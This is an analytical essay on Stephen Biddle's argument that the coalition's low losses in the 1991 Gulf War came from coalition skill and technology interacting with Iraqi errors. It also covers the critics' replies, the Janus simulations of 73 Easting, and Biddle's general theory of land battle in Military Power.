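# Stephen Biddle's explanation of Desert Storm: skill, technology and Iraqi error

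## The 1991 result and the explanations Biddle rejected

In Operation Desert Storm, in January and February 1991, a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, which Iraq had invaded the previous August. The coalition won quickly and lost very few people, and defence analysts spent the next decade arguing about why. Many concluded that precision weapons and better information had transformed war, a thesis known as the revolution in military affairs. Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist then at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the US Defense Department, thought they had misread the war. In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) argued that coalition losses were so low because advanced technology, skilled coalition troops and serious Iraqi mistakes acted together, and that none of these would have been enough alone. Much of the article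 tests the simpler explanations others had offered.

### The war

The war began on 17 January 1991 with an air campaign of about six weeks. Coalition aircraft first crippled the Iraqi air defences and destroyed parts of the command network, then bombed ground targets almost unopposed for more than a month. Meanwhile coalition ground forces secretly moved west, placing two army corps opposite the Iraqis' far right flank. The Iraqi army in and around Kuwait stood in three layers. Conscripts in 26 infantry divisions held a fortified belt at the front, and nine better mechanised divisions of the regular army stood behind them. Eight divisions of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best-equipped and most loyal troops, stood well to the rear.

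The ground attack opened on 24 February. Two US Marine divisions drove straight into the fortified belt near the coast, while the main force swung round its western end in the "left hook". The conscripts offered little resistance and surrendered in large numbers, but the Republican Guard fought. By 26 February the surviving Iraqis were trying to retreat through Basra, and perhaps three Guard divisions and three army armoured divisions had taken up blocking positions to keep the road open. The US VII Corps took about 41 hours to break through them, destroying as many as 1,350 tanks and 1,224 armoured troop carriers on Biddle's figures. It lost no more than 36 armoured vehicles to enemy fire, and 47 of its soldiers died.

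### Low losses, not victory

Over the whole war, the coalition deployed 795,000 troops and about 240 of them died, fewer than one in 3,000. Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967, until then the model of a low-casualty victory, was more than ten times as high. Germany's rate in the blitzkriegs of 1939 and 1940 was more than twenty times as high, and the rate for the US Marines who stormed the Pacific island of Tarawa in 1943 was about a thousand times as high.

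The best published forecast of coalition casualties was too high by a factor of three, and the next best by a factor of six. Most were too high by more than a factor of ten, and some official projections reportedly by a factor of more than 200. According to *The Perfect Enemy*, by the political scientist John Mueller (1995), Washington had set the limit of tolerable American casualties at about 9,000. The war killed 148 Americans.

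Biddle is trying to explain this loss rate, not the coalition's victory. He returned to the point in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997), a long reply to his critics. Informed people expected the coalition to win and to lose far fewer soldiers than Iraq. Some forecasters had used Israel's 1967 victory as their model. If the coalition had only matched Israel's result from 24 years earlier, there would have been little reason to talk of a revolution. A cause can fully explain why Iraq lost Kuwait without explaining the loss rate.

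### The two standard accounts

The orthodox explanation credits coalition technology. Biddle names "Desert Storm and Deterrence", a 1991 essay by William Perry, later US secretary of defense, as one of its earliest and most influential statements. In the main version of this explanation, new surveillance systems, stealth, precision guidance and air-defence suppression let coalition aircraft control the sky and made them deadlier against ground troops. Bombing then destroyed the Iraqis' equipment and their will to fight before coalition soldiers had to do much close fighting. Other writers emphasized the M1A1 tank, whose thermal sights, new armour and depleted-uranium shells let its crew destroy Iraqi tanks from beyond the range at which the Iraqis could fire back. A third group credited the left hook, arguing that it spared the coalition a costly frontal assault. New navigation equipment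 had made this manoeuvre possible across trackless desert.

The air-power explanation has lasted longest. Eliot Cohen, in *The Mystique of U.S. Air Power* (1994), attributed the rise in air power's reputation directly to its success in the Gulf. To explain who won, Adrian Lewis states flatly in *Persian Gulf War* that "air power won the Gulf war", and adds that the Iraqi army deserved considerable blame for its own defeat.

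Mueller gave the fullest case for the opposite view, that Iraq's weakness decided the outcome. He argued that the Iraqi forces had little or no intention of fighting and that their will "had been substantially broken before a shot was fired". He also thought there were far fewer of them than the Pentagon claimed. The official estimate was 545,000 Iraqi troops in the theatre when the war began. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, a study the US Air Force commissioned from independent analysts, put the figure at no more than 336,000, and a congressional report put it at about 183,000 at the start of the ground war.

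Mueller attributes much of the shortfall in Iraqi troops to soldiers who went home on leave before the war and never came back. Iraqi units often gave their men a week at home for every three or four at the front. Once the bombing began, the army cancelled leave, and anyone who wanted to desert would have had to walk through a hundred miles of foreign desert and get past execution squads. If Mueller is right about the timing, most of the desertion credited to air power happened before the bombing began.

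### What the bombing left

If the air campaign explains the low losses, Iraq should have had few weapons left with crews willing to fight on 24 February. Biddle checked this against the Air Power Survey's data. On average, the bombing had destroyed about 48 percent of Iraq's tanks, 30 percent of its armoured troop carriers and just under 60 percent of its artillery. About 2,000 tanks and 2,100 other armoured vehicles survived. The damage was very uneven, and the Republican Guard, the force most willing to fight, had lost less than 24 percent of its tanks.

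Advocates of air power have claimed higher losses. *The Measure of Airpower*, an editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, puts the share of Iraqi armour destroyed before the ground offensive at two-thirds. Even a loss that large would not support the argument, because it would still have left more than 2,000 armoured vehicles, based on the starting totals that Biddle's figures imply.

Surviving tanks mattered only if their crews fought, which is the harder part of the test. No one knows how many crews did, but Biddle cites evidence from several battles that many did. At 73 Easting, where a US cavalry regiment met a Guard brigade on 26 February, American crews heard small-arms fire hitting their vehicles from a few hundred metres away, and the Iraqis counterattacked after dark. The crews of the blocking force had not deserted before the fighting either, since they had driven their vehicles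 into position only a few days earlier.

As a cautious minimum, Biddle counted only the remnants of five divisions known to have resisted VII Corps, which had at least 600 tanks and 600 other armoured vehicles. His maximum was everything that survived the bombing, about 4,100 vehicles. The whole German army in Normandy had fewer than 500 tanks in July 1944, and it did the Allies a great deal of harm. The bombing removed roughly half of Iraq's tanks, but judging by past battles, the remaining force should have killed many more attackers than it did.

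### Better tanks, a cleverer plan, bigger numbers

The coalition's ground forces did not all have the same tanks, so their losses offer a natural test of the claim about tanks. The two Marine divisions fought mainly in the M60A1, a 1960s design without the M1A1's composite armour, 120 mm gun or depleted-uranium ammunition, and most of their M60A1s lacked thermal sights. The Marines lost fewer tanks than the Army, both in number and as a share of their strength. Lightly armoured vehicles, including the Army's Bradleys and the British Warriors, also did a lot of close fighting, and very few were lost.

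This is good evidence that the best tank was not necessary, but weaker evidence that the Marines would have done as well anywhere on the front. Their opponents included regular army divisions that fought back, but bombing had hit those divisions harder than it had hit the Guard. The Marine Corps also estimated that most of the Iraqi armoured vehicles destroyed in its sector had nobody inside.

Biddle's other test of ground technology comes from the National Training Center, the US Army's exercise ground in the Mojave Desert. Visiting American units with M1A1s fight mock battles there against a resident opposing force that plays an enemy with simulated T-72s, the Soviet-designed tank that the Republican Guard used. Over hundreds of these battles, the opposing force has almost always won despite having the worse tanks. Biddle attributes this to its very high skill. It also knows the ground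 intimately, and the exercise measures simulated hits, not deaths. Still, if M1A1s alone guaranteed victories with few losses, their crews should not lose so regularly to T-72s in any setting.

The left hook does not explain the coalition's light losses. It outflanked the fortified belt, where the conscripts were barely resisting. The serious fighting came afterwards, when VII Corps attacked the Republican Guard's prepared positions head-on, from the direction the Iraqis expected. The Marines had attacked frontally from the start, and neither they nor VII Corps suffered heavy losses.

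Numerical superiority doesn't explain the result either, although the coalition clearly had more troops in the theatre as a whole. Casualties depend on the balance of forces where the fighting happens, and there the coalition often had no advantage or was outnumbered. At Medina Ridge a Guard brigade defended a front of under 10 kilometres, at the dense end of what a Western army would consider normal, against an American brigade of about its own size. Soldiers usually consider it unwise to attack at even odds, but the American brigade destroyed the Iraqi armour in 40 minutes and lost no one. At 73 Easting the attackers were outnumbered.

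### Skill, and the comparison with 1967

The remaining explanation is the gap in skill and morale. Biddle accepts that it was large but objects that large gaps were nothing new. The Israelis in 1967, the British against the Italians in North Africa in 1941 and the Royal Marines against Argentine conscripts in 1982 all faced much weaker opponents, yet their loss rates were at least ten times the coalition's. Skill alone could explain the unprecedented result in 1991 only if the gap was also unprecedented, and nobody has shown that it was. Mueller even remarks in a footnote that no Arab army had ever done well in conventional war against a reasonably skilled European-style one. Biddle replied that if Iraqi incompetence was typical, it cannot by itself explain an unprecedented result.

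Biddle used the 1967 war to estimate how much the causes would have to contribute if the result came from several modest effects added together. In that war an Arab force with 2,250 tanks killed about 300 Israeli tanks, or one for every 7.5 of its own. In 1991 at least 1,200 resisting Iraqi armoured vehicles killed about 40 coalition ones, 15 of them tanks, or one for every 30. The Iraqi count already excludes the tanks that bombing destroyed and, at its lower bound of 1,200, the crews that may not have fought. Better ground weapons, the skill gap and superior numbers would therefore together have to explain a roughly fourfold fall in the kill rate, and Biddle thought each looked too weak when he examined it separately.

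Biddle acknowledges that the figure is crude. It compares tanks in one war with armoured vehicles of all kinds in the other. The fall is more than fivefold if only tanks are counted on both sides (600 Iraqi tanks for 15 coalition tanks lost), only twofold if all 40 kills are credited to the 600 tanks, and nearly fourteenfold if all 4,100 surviving vehicles resisted. Mines, guns and infantry rockets also destroy tanks. Biddle argues that the obvious corrections would widen the gap, because anti-tank weapons had improved since 1967 and because Israeli aircraft destroyed some of the 2,250 Arab tanks before they could meet an Israeli one.

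Another of Biddle's own examples raises a more awkward problem. In July 1944 a German force with 230 tanks destroyed 500 British and Canadian tanks in defeating Operation Goodwood, an Allied armoured attack in Normandy. That is more than two kills per tank, about sixteen times the Arab rate in 1967, and thermal sights and guided bombs had nothing to do with the difference. Defenders' performance has evidently varied far more than fourfold for reasons older than this technology, presumably including skill. The comparison therefore cannot rule out that the Iraqis of 1991 were just a good deal worse than the Arab armies of 1967. Biddle claims only that the case for adding up separate causes is "far from made", which seems right. The tenfold gap in loss rates also depends partly on the denominator, since deaths per soldier deployed will look low for any army that keeps a large share of its people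 in the rear.

### The defence of air power

The sharpest objections came from people who thought Biddle had given the bombing too little weight. In 1997 the journal *International Security*, which had published his article, printed replies by Thomas Keaney, who co-wrote the Air Power Survey's summary report, and by Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts. Biddle quotes all three at length to answer them.

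Keaney held that the air campaign had left Iraqi soldiers throughout the theatre unwilling or unable to respond, so that the ground forces met only "isolated pockets of resistance". On this view, 73 Easting was one of the few places where the Iraqis had massed on a front of any size. Biddle replied that the blocking force had at least 1,200 armoured vehicles, arrayed in depth along more than 80 kilometres, and that 73 Easting involved about 100 of those vehicles and 15 kilometres of that front. VII Corps' other battles against the same force had gone much the same way. Biddle could also have cited Keaney's own summary report, which he had quoted in 1996. It concluded that the loss of equipment "was not decisive in any direct way".

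Mahnken and Watts went further, writing that by the time the ground war began, air power had "blinded, bloodied, pinned down, and frustrated" about fifty Iraqi divisions, and that the units that survived to fight were irrelevant to the outcome. They cited Iraqi prisoners who believed that two or three more weeks of bombing would have forced the army to withdraw for lack of supplies. Biddle replied that the Iraqis had moved about five divisions across VII Corps' path after the ground war started. They had also moved several brigades into close combat with the Marines at the Burqan oil field without significant losses to air attack on the way. He added that the Guard's bunkers held plenty of food, water and ammunition.

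Biddle's case is stronger on the facts, though he grants that some Iraqi movements suffered badly from air attack and that some divisions ran short of supplies. But the two sides are also partly answering different questions. If the prisoners were right that a few more weeks of bombing would have emptied Kuwait of Iraqi troops, that would show that air power could have won the war, but it would not explain why the troops who attacked came through almost unharmed when defenders shot at them.

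Both replies suggested that bombing could have caused the Iraqis' incompetence, in which case air power would explain their errors too. Biddle answered that the Iraqis had fought hardly any better in the Iran–Iraq War of the 1980s, when they faced no serious threat from the air. He accepted that bombing made their failings worse.

Mahnken and Watts also proposed a rival explanation based on "situation awareness", roughly how accurately each side perceives what is happening on the battlefield, and friction. Friction is the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term for the confusion and accident that make simple things difficult in war. They illustrated their explanation with two Iraqi attacks, at Burqan and at the Saudi town of Khafji. Biddle thought these were poor examples, because both attacks surprised the coalition and the Iraqis still lost heavily, which is not what one would expect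 if awareness were the deciding factor. He allowed that the coalition might have recovered quickly and seen more than the Iraqis over the battle as a whole, but objected that without a way to measure awareness, no battle could count against the theory. He still considered accurate perception an important product of skilled people using the right equipment, and thought his own explanation could account for it.

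Four years later Daryl Press, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, criticized the air-power school more radically in an article whose title called air power's role in the war a "myth". According to the summary in the Belfer Center's *International Security* (2001), Press used detailed evidence from the four-day ground campaign to conclude that air power was "neither sufficient nor necessary" in defeating Iraq. He credited the lopsided result to the great superiority of American and British ground troops in training and equipment, and to Iraq's poor timing in invading Kuwait.

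*Airpower in the Gulf War* (2007), a critical post on the blog Defense Statecraft, lists the five effects of bombing that Press looked for and did not find. He argued that bombing had not critically impaired the Iraqis' ability to manoeuvre, their command and communications, their supplies or their morale, and had not destroyed enough of their forces to matter. The blogger disagreed, arguing that losing about 40 percent of its armoured vehicles is a serious blow to an army that is already outclassed, and that what Press took for bravery might have been desperation. The blogger also noted that the front line, where the bombing was heaviest, did collapse.

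Press's argument supports Biddle's finding that a substantial Iraqi army was still there to fight, but it goes further than Biddle, who calls air power an important contributor to the low losses, largely through its indirect effects on the ground battle. Press was also explaining Iraq's defeat, and the blogger's objections have some force against him there. They bear much less on the loss rate, because the collapse of the conscripts under bombing doesn't explain why the Guard, which bombing had hurt least, stood and fought but killed almost nobody.

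## How Iraqi errors and coalition technology combined

Biddle argues that the causes of the coalition's low losses strengthened one another. The coalition's new weapons made a defender's mistakes much more damaging, and its crews were skilled enough to exploit those mistakes. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one cause depends on whether another is present. Most of the detailed evidence for it comes from one battle.

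### 73 Easting

The battle of 73 Easting was named after a line on a military map because the flat desert had no landmarks. On the afternoon of 26 February, three troops of the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment drove through a sandstorm into a brigade of the Tawakalna, a Republican Guard division. One troop, with nine M1A1 tanks and 12 Bradleys, hit 37 T-72s and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. The Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles in the battle, while their fire destroyed one Bradley and killed one American.

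According to *Certain Victory*, the US Army's history of the war by Robert Scales and colleagues (1993), visibility was under 1,000 metres, but the Americans had thermal sights, which form an image from heat, and opened fire at 2,400 metres. The Iraqis had set their guns for 1,800 metres, so nearly all their shells fell short. They also aimed at the flashes of American guns, assuming that the tanks were standing still, but the tanks were firing on the move. The regiment's crews hit with 182 of their 215 shots.

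Researchers from the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Army and a Pentagon research agency later reconstructed the battle minute by minute. They surveyed the ground, interviewed the participants, and played the reconstruction back to them to fill gaps and resolve contradictions. This produced an unusually full record of who did what, including Iraqi errors.

### Three errors and the weapons that exploited them

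The Guard parked its tanks on the surface and heaped loose sand around them, whereas a Western army digs its tanks into the ground and hides the soil. The heaps were the only features on the plain, and they made the Iraqi positions visible from thousands of metres away. The regiment's standing practice was to fire at any heap, even if the crew hadn't seen a vehicle behind it. Sand barely slows a modern tank shell, and American crews watched their rounds pass through the heap and the vehicle and continue into the distance. If a tank is properly dug in, a thermal sight can't find it below ground level, and the same gun can't shoot through enough earth to reach it.

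Nobody warned the main Iraqi position that an attack was coming. Armies post small detachments forward to radio such warnings, and if check-ins are scheduled, a missed one can also signal an attack. The Iraqi outposts were apparently destroyed without sending a message, and the local commander did not treat their silence as a sign of attack. According to the historian Stephen Bourque's *Correcting Myths about the Persian Gulf War* (1997), the division's commander knew by early that morning that he faced a large American force, but this information never reached the front-line crews.

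Air power made this failure much more damaging, mainly by changing how tank crews behaved rather than by destroying tanks. The defending Iraqi commander said he had lost only 2 of his 39 T-72s to five weeks of air attack. But his soldiers knew that aircraft targeted vehicles and that a tank could do almost nothing to stop them, so fewer men stayed in the tanks on watch. Because every attack for weeks had come from the air, they had also learned to run for shelter when something exploded. Many crews mistook the first American tank shells for bombs and stayed under cover, or left their tanks to find it. Once they realized their mistake, they had to return to their tanks under fire. In one troop's sector, the Americans observed no return fire until 18 minutes after first contact with the main Iraqi line. With proper warning, the crews would already have been in their tanks, and the bombing would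 not have had this effect.

The habit occasionally helped the Iraqis. Bourque reports that when the US 1st Infantry Division took over the attack that night, empty tanks with cold engines did not show up in its thermal sights, and American vehicles drove past some of them. Iraqi infantry then fired on the Americans from behind. In the confusion, the Americans destroyed five tanks and four Bradleys of their own, and six soldiers died.

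The Guard also failed to coordinate its artillery, infantry and tanks. It counterattacked at 73 Easting without scouting the American positions, with hardly any artillery support or smoke, and with no units providing covering fire. Iraqi gunners could not adjust their fire to follow moving targets. Farther north, *Certain Victory* reports, they kept shelling preselected spots, often marked with metal drums, which American drivers learned to avoid. American radar traced the shells back to the guns, which American artillery silenced within minutes. The Iraqi artillery units might have escaped by moving after they fired, but they proved unable to do so.

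Defenders had made similar mistakes long before 1991 and suffered less for them. Biddle cites the German offensive of March 1918, when British errors let the Germans break through and advance 40 miles, but the British position survived and the Germans suffered about 250,000 casualties. Infantry with light machine guns could exploit a badly prepared position only from within about 100 metres, whereas an M1A1 tank could do so from 3,000 metres.

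### Refighting the battle

Biddle tested the idea with runs of Janus, a US Army combat simulation that represents individual vehicles. The runs varied two of the three Iraqi errors (poor positions and lack of warning), two coalition technologies (thermal sights and air supremacy) and the American formation. The attackers had 68 armoured vehicles.

| Iraqi errors | Coalition technology | US formation | US vehicles lost |
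|---|---|---|---|
| Poor positions, no warning (base case) | Full | Concentrated | 2 |
| Neither | Full | Concentrated | Nearly 50 |
| No warning only | Full | Concentrated | 5 |
| Poor positions only | Full | Concentrated | About 2 |
| Poor positions only | No thermal sights | Concentrated | 39 |
| Poor positions, no warning | No thermal sights | Concentrated | 16 |
| Poor positions, no warning | No thermal sights or air supremacy | Concentrated | 40 |
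| Poor positions, no warning | Full | Strung out | More than 25 |

In the simulation, correcting the Iraqi positions alone raises American losses from 2 vehicles to 5, and correcting the warning alone leaves them at 2. Correcting both raises losses to nearly 50, whereas adding or multiplying the two separate effects would give only 5.

The jump is so large because either error alone was enough for the attackers to succeed. If the tanks stood in the open, thermal sights gave the Americans a range advantage of more than 1,600 metres, whether or not the Iraqi crews were alert. If the crews were out of their vehicles, the Americans could drive up and shoot even well dug-in tanks before anyone fired back. The result changed only when the Iraqis corrected both errors, and their losses fell from 86 vehicles to about 30. A warned crew could then keep its tank entirely below ground while the commander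 watched from his hatch, and drive up a ramp to fire when he saw a target. In a sandstorm he would not see the Americans until they were close, so the tank would stay hidden until then and they would have nothing to shoot at.

Technology also determined how much the Iraqis gained by correcting a single mistake. When the Americans had thermal sights, warning the crews gained the Iraqis nothing as long as their tanks stood behind sand. Without the sights, the same warning raised American losses from 16 vehicles to 39. When the Americans had neither thermal sights nor air supremacy, they lost 40 vehicles to Iraqis who made both mistakes. It makes sense that the last two figures nearly match, because warning puts the crews back in their tanks and so removes the indirect benefit of air supremacy.

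Good weapons did not make up for a badly handled attack. In the last simulation run, the regiment arrived in nine groups, three kilometres apart, as a poorly trained unit might after a long march. Each group could destroy many tanks at long range, but the surviving tanks could still fire back once the group came within sight.

### How far to trust the simulation

The base case came close to the real battle, with two American vehicles lost instead of one. But by default Janus gives every crew American standards of gunnery and maintenance, so even in the base case the simulated Iraqis were much better soldiers than the real ones. The run with both errors corrected simulates an army of American quality using Iraqi equipment. Biddle says the Guard could not have achieved this result just by digging deeper and posting better lookouts.

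The results also depend heavily on how the tanks were dug in. In the US Army's own runs, the improved positions hid a tank's hull but left its turret exposed, and the results were much closer to those of Biddle's runs with one error corrected. Biddle considers this only a partial correction, because Western armies dig a ramp that lets the whole tank drop out of sight. But according to Bourque, the Iraqis had dug their tanks in with only the turrets exposed since the war with Iran. A Guard brigade that followed its own methods perfectly would therefore have had positions like those in the Army's runs, and would probably still have inflicted few losses. The figure of nearly 50 depends on the brigade using Western methods and carrying them out as competently as a Western army.

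Every simulation run also kept the vehicles on their historical routes. Biddle cites an officer of the regiment who said he would have used the same plan in every run, but a commander who is losing vehicles quickly may abandon his plan. When the 1st Infantry Division's night attack turned into a confused close fight, one brigade commander pulled his battalions back and used artillery on the Iraqi infantry. Against a better defence, real American forces might therefore have advanced more slowly and suffered fewer losses than the simulated ones.

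No reported run tested older technology against an error-free defence. This is a serious gap because Biddle suggests that new weapons may change little between equally skilled armies. With full technology, the attackers still lost nearly 50 of their 68 vehicles to a good defence, so the technology did not keep losses low. It would still have helped considerably if attackers without it would have lost all 68 vehicles and destroyed almost nothing. But if they would also have lost about 50, the technology made no difference against skilled opponents.

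The American side of the skill gap is also hard to measure. In *Unit Training in the Gulf War*, Horowitz, Orlansky and colleagues (1995) looked for a link between how American units had trained and how they fought, and included 73 Easting as a case study. They found strong evidence that the units had trained conscientiously and fought remarkably well, but the Defense Department had not kept the data needed to connect the two. Skill in Biddle's argument therefore means conduct observed in battle, such as accurate shooting and a tight formation, and there is no independent measure of it from before the war.

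Mahnken and Watts, who had defended the importance of air power, objected that Biddle's analysis rested "almost entirely" on a computer reconstruction of one brief battle, and Keaney argued much the same. Biddle replied that the Janus simulation took up about eight of the article's 40 pages, and that he had used it only to test his new explanation, having rejected the existing ones on other evidence. This is a fair defence of his case against the existing explanations, but his claim that skilled Iraqis would have inflicted heavy losses depends much more on Janus, because there was no skilled Iraqi defence in the war to observe. The other main support for that claim is the opposing force's record at the National Training Center.

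Some of the real fighting weakly supports the same conclusion. Bourque describes an American cavalry squadron in Bradleys that ran into a hastily dug-in Iraqi tank unit waiting for a fight. The Iraqis hit and damaged nine of 13 Bradleys, and the squadron withdrew after more than an hour without progress. Nearby, an Iraqi armoured brigade limited an American brigade's advance to four kilometres in 12 hours. Even in these fights, few Americans died. The squadron lost two soldiers, at least one of them to American fire.

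### Press's case for overdetermination

In a 1997 reply to Biddle, Daryl Press disputed the claim that the outcome depended on an interaction between skill and technology. He argued that it was overdetermined. Either superior skill or superior technology would have been enough to produce it, so neither was necessary. According to Biddle, Press cited a battle in support of each half of this argument.

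Biddle's evidence for the role of skill was the Iraqi counterattack at the Burqan oil field, which Marines without the Army's modern equipment defeated without loss. The Marines' official history, *The 1st Marine Division in Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, describes one such exchange. A dug-in infantry company that the Iraqis had not seen fired light anti-tank weapons into their flank. The attack faltered, giving a tank battalion time to position its companies for a counterattack.

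Biddle answered that defending is much easier than attacking. Skilled defenders had repelled attacks almost without loss before, as an Israeli force did against an Iraqi armoured division in 1973. Most of the coalition's ground combat, however, consisted of assaults on prepared positions, which normally bring heavy losses. Press had anticipated this objection, pointing out that the Marines also attacked at Burqan. But there they attacked Iraqis who were advancing or assembling in the open, and soldiers usually think that skill matters more in such encounters than in any other kind of fight. When the Marines did assault prepared positions, they had air supremacy. Burqan therefore doesn't show that skilled troops with older technology could have made those assaults with so few losses.

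Press cited a fight at Wadi al-Batin, where American tanks met the Guard at short range, to show that technology was sufficient. He wrote that the T-72s were "simply unable to penetrate the advanced armor" of the American tank. Biddle identifies the American unit as the 3rd Armored Division in his 1996 text and the 1st Armored Division in his 1997 text. *Certain Victory*, which he cites in both, confirms that it was the 1st. A battalion task force from the division's 3rd Brigade attacked at night with 41 tanks against more than 150 armoured vehicles. The Americans later counted 76 wrecked T-72s. They lost four M1A1s, but none of their soldiers died.

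Biddle replied that the armour had hardly been tested, because the Iraqis shot so badly. The T-72s scored between 4 and 11 hits, though they were firing from stationary positions at exposed targets at point-blank range. The known hits on the sides and rear of M1A1s penetrated the armour. Skilled defenders try to hit tanks there, and in the Second World War about 70 percent of German hits on Sherman tanks struck the side or rear. Biddle added that an army also needs thinly armoured vehicles. If the Iraqis had destroyed 10 or 20 percent of those, coalition casualties would have been far higher even without the loss of a single M1A1.

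Biddle went too far in writing that short range was the only sign, even a partial one, of Iraqi skill in this battle. The history he cites describes a commander who hid his tanks behind a ridge, so that the Americans came within 1,000 metres before seeing them. The tanks were hull-down behind thick dirt walls, and he had scattered mines over the rough ground in front. He had avoided some of the mistakes made at 73 Easting, and the Americans still won easily. Press could fairly count this result in his favour, but Biddle's theory also predicts it, since in the simulation a partly corrected defence did hardly better than the original.

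The four lost tanks raise another difficulty for Biddle, because the loss rate he wants to explain is measured in deaths, while the Janus results are measured in vehicles. At Wadi al-Batin the ammunition in one M1A1 exploded, but panels in the turret directed the blast outwards and the crew escaped. Heavy tank losses might therefore have killed fewer people than the same losses in an earlier war. Biddle answers that the panels don't help when a shell enters the crew compartment, and that men who escape a burning tank must then survive small-arms and artillery fire.

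Neither battle provides the evidence Press needs. To show that technology was sufficient, he would need a skilled Iraqi defence that failed anyway, but he himself wrote that Iraqi troops were far less skilled "in every engagement". To show that skill was sufficient, he would need successful assaults on prepared positions by attackers without modern technology on the ground or in the air. Biddle's simulation runs show a narrower kind of overdetermination. When the Americans had full technology and handled the attack well, either Iraqi error was sufficient to keep American losses low, so removing one error changed little. But American losses rose steeply when the Iraqis made neither error, and also when the Americans lost both technologies.

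Biddle's explanation of the loss rate is more convincing than Press's, although his estimate of what a skilled defence would have done depends heavily on a simulation. His comparison with earlier lopsided wars does not rely on the simulation, and it is also evidence against the idea that skill alone was enough. Press is more convincing about why the victory was one-sided. He put Israel's win in 1967 in the same class as the coalition's in 1991, and Biddle agrees that superior skill alone produced a one-sided result in 1967. A skilled coalition with older weapons could probably have routed the Iraqis too, but with more deaths. Press has no comparable example of technology alone producing such a victory, and the Americans lost more vehicles than they destroyed in the simulated battle against an error-free defence.

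## The general theory in Military Power

Since the 1991 war included no skilled Iraqi defence, Biddle turned to other wars for evidence in *Military Power* (2004), which offers a general theory of land battle. Its central claim is that force employment, the way an army uses its troops and weapons, does more than numbers or technology to decide battles. Numbers and technology still matter, but how much depends on force employment.

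Part of the theory is older than Biddle's work on the Gulf. In *Defense at Low Force Levels*, Biddle, Gray and colleagues (1991) asked whether NATO could defend Europe with far fewer troops after the Cold War. Many analysts believed that a defence needed at least one division for every 25 to 30 kilometres of front, however small the attacking army was. The team wrote equations for a campaign, tested them with the Janus simulation, and concluded that no such minimum exists. A thin defence favours the attacker, but how much depends on the attacker's numbers and on both sides' weapons and doctrine.

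### How the modern system works

By 1914 artillery and machine guns had become so deadly that massed troops advancing across open ground had little chance of surviving. Armies spent the First World War looking for a way to move under fire, and by 1918 they had converged on much the same methods, which Biddle calls the modern system.

Cover stops bullets and shell fragments, while concealment only prevents the enemy from seeing a target. A soldier in a ditch has both, and a soldier behind a hedge has only concealment. Cover and concealment both reduce the value of a better gun or sensor, because a weapon that can kill at three kilometres gains nothing from its range if its crew can't find a target.

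Patches of cover are usually small, so a dense formation won't fit into them. Dispersion lets soldiers use this cover and means that a single shell hits fewer of them. But an officer cannot direct soldiers spread over a wide area, so junior leaders have to choose their own routes and timing. Biddle calls this small-unit independent manoeuvre.

Attackers must still cross the gaps between pieces of cover. They do this with suppression, which is fire meant to keep the defenders' heads down, not necessarily to kill them. The effect ends when the firing stops, so one group has to shoot while another moves. Combined arms means using infantry, tanks, artillery and aircraft together so that each makes up for the weaknesses of the others. Tanks have armour and heavy guns, for example, but their crews see poorly at close range and need infantry to find hidden anti-tank teams.

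In a campaign, the attacker can choose where to strike. It can thin out its quiet sectors and mass troops at one point, which Biddle calls differential concentration, while the defender has to guard the whole front. The defender counters this with depth and reserves. Positions that extend many kilometres to the rear force the attacker to keep fighting, and the delay lets reserves reach the threatened sector and counterattack. If the attacker gets through all the positions before the reserves can respond, it achieves a breakthrough and can destroy the headquarters and supplies behind them. Breakthroughs are rare, but they can gain a lot of ground quickly and with few losses.

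These methods are hard to learn, and many governments have reasons to avoid them. Defence in depth means giving up territory at the start of a war. An authoritarian ruler may not want junior officers who act independently, and short-term conscripts may leave before they have mastered the methods. A state can therefore buy modern weapons much more easily than it can adopt the modern system.

### The formal model

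*Military Power* measures success by ground gained, casualties and duration. Biddle treats these separately because commanders can often trade one for another, for instance by accepting more deaths to finish sooner. The theory covers conventional land warfare between armies since about 1900, but not guerrilla, naval or nuclear war.

An appendix turns the theory into equations. In outline, an offensive is a contest between an attacker trying to get through a defended zone and a defender trying to move reserves in front of it:

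1. Each side starts with a number of troops and a level of technology. The model dates technology by the average year in which a side's main aircraft and armoured vehicles were introduced, weighted by how many of each it used.
2. The defender spreads its forward troops evenly along the front, because it doesn't know where the attack will come. It also chooses how deep its positions go, how many troops to hold in reserve and how far to expose the forward troops.
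3. The attacker chooses how wide a sector to attack and how fast to advance. The model defines this speed as the distance to the objective divided by the planned time, counting preparation.
4. The attacker advances and takes losses while the defender's reserves move towards the sector.
5. If the ground gained exceeds the depth of the defence, the attacker has broken through. Otherwise the defender has contained the attack.

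In this model, an attacker that goes too fast has no time to use cover or organize supporting fire, and its losses can stop it before it gets through. The defender's reserves can also move too fast. In some cases the model predicts that slower reserves will contain an attack that faster ones would not, presumably because troops hurrying along roads are easier to hit.

The effect of technology depends mainly on how exposed troops are. New weapons have made troops in the open much more vulnerable, but have had much less effect on troops who are hidden, dispersed and under cover. Biddle therefore predicts that each generation of weapons will widen the gap between armies that have mastered the modern system and armies that have not. When both sides have mastered it, results should change little over time. Superior numbers also help only if the extra troops survive long enough to fight.

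The 1996 simulations did not include older technology against an error-free defence, the case that would test this, so the book needed evidence from outside the Gulf.

### The cases of 1918, 1944 and 1991

Biddle chose two of the book's three case studies because the usual theories make clear but wrong predictions about them. The first is Operation Michael, the German offensive of March 1918. Theories that divide history into periods favouring attack or defence firmly class 1918 as favouring defence. The Germans also had very few tanks and only a modest advantage in numbers, so the usual theories predict that the British line would hold. But the British had put too much of their strength near the front, and German infantry using the new methods broke through. The Germans failed to turn the breakthrough into a decisive victory.

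Operation Goodwood, in July 1944, is the reverse case. The British had masses of tanks, air superiority and far more troops, in a period that supposedly favoured the attacker. They attacked on a narrow front, with tanks in the open and too little infantry beside them, and failed against a deep, well-hidden German defence with large reserves.

Biddle discusses rival explanations for both battles. Fog helped the Germans in 1918, and some historians attribute Goodwood's failure to better German tanks or say that the British commander, Bernard Montgomery, never intended a breakthrough. Still, the two battles are strong evidence against the idea that the weapons of a period determine whether attack or defence succeeds. They are weaker evidence about the effect of a technological lead, because the armies in each battle had weapons of roughly the same generation, so neither case shows what happens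 when one skilled army has much newer weapons than another.

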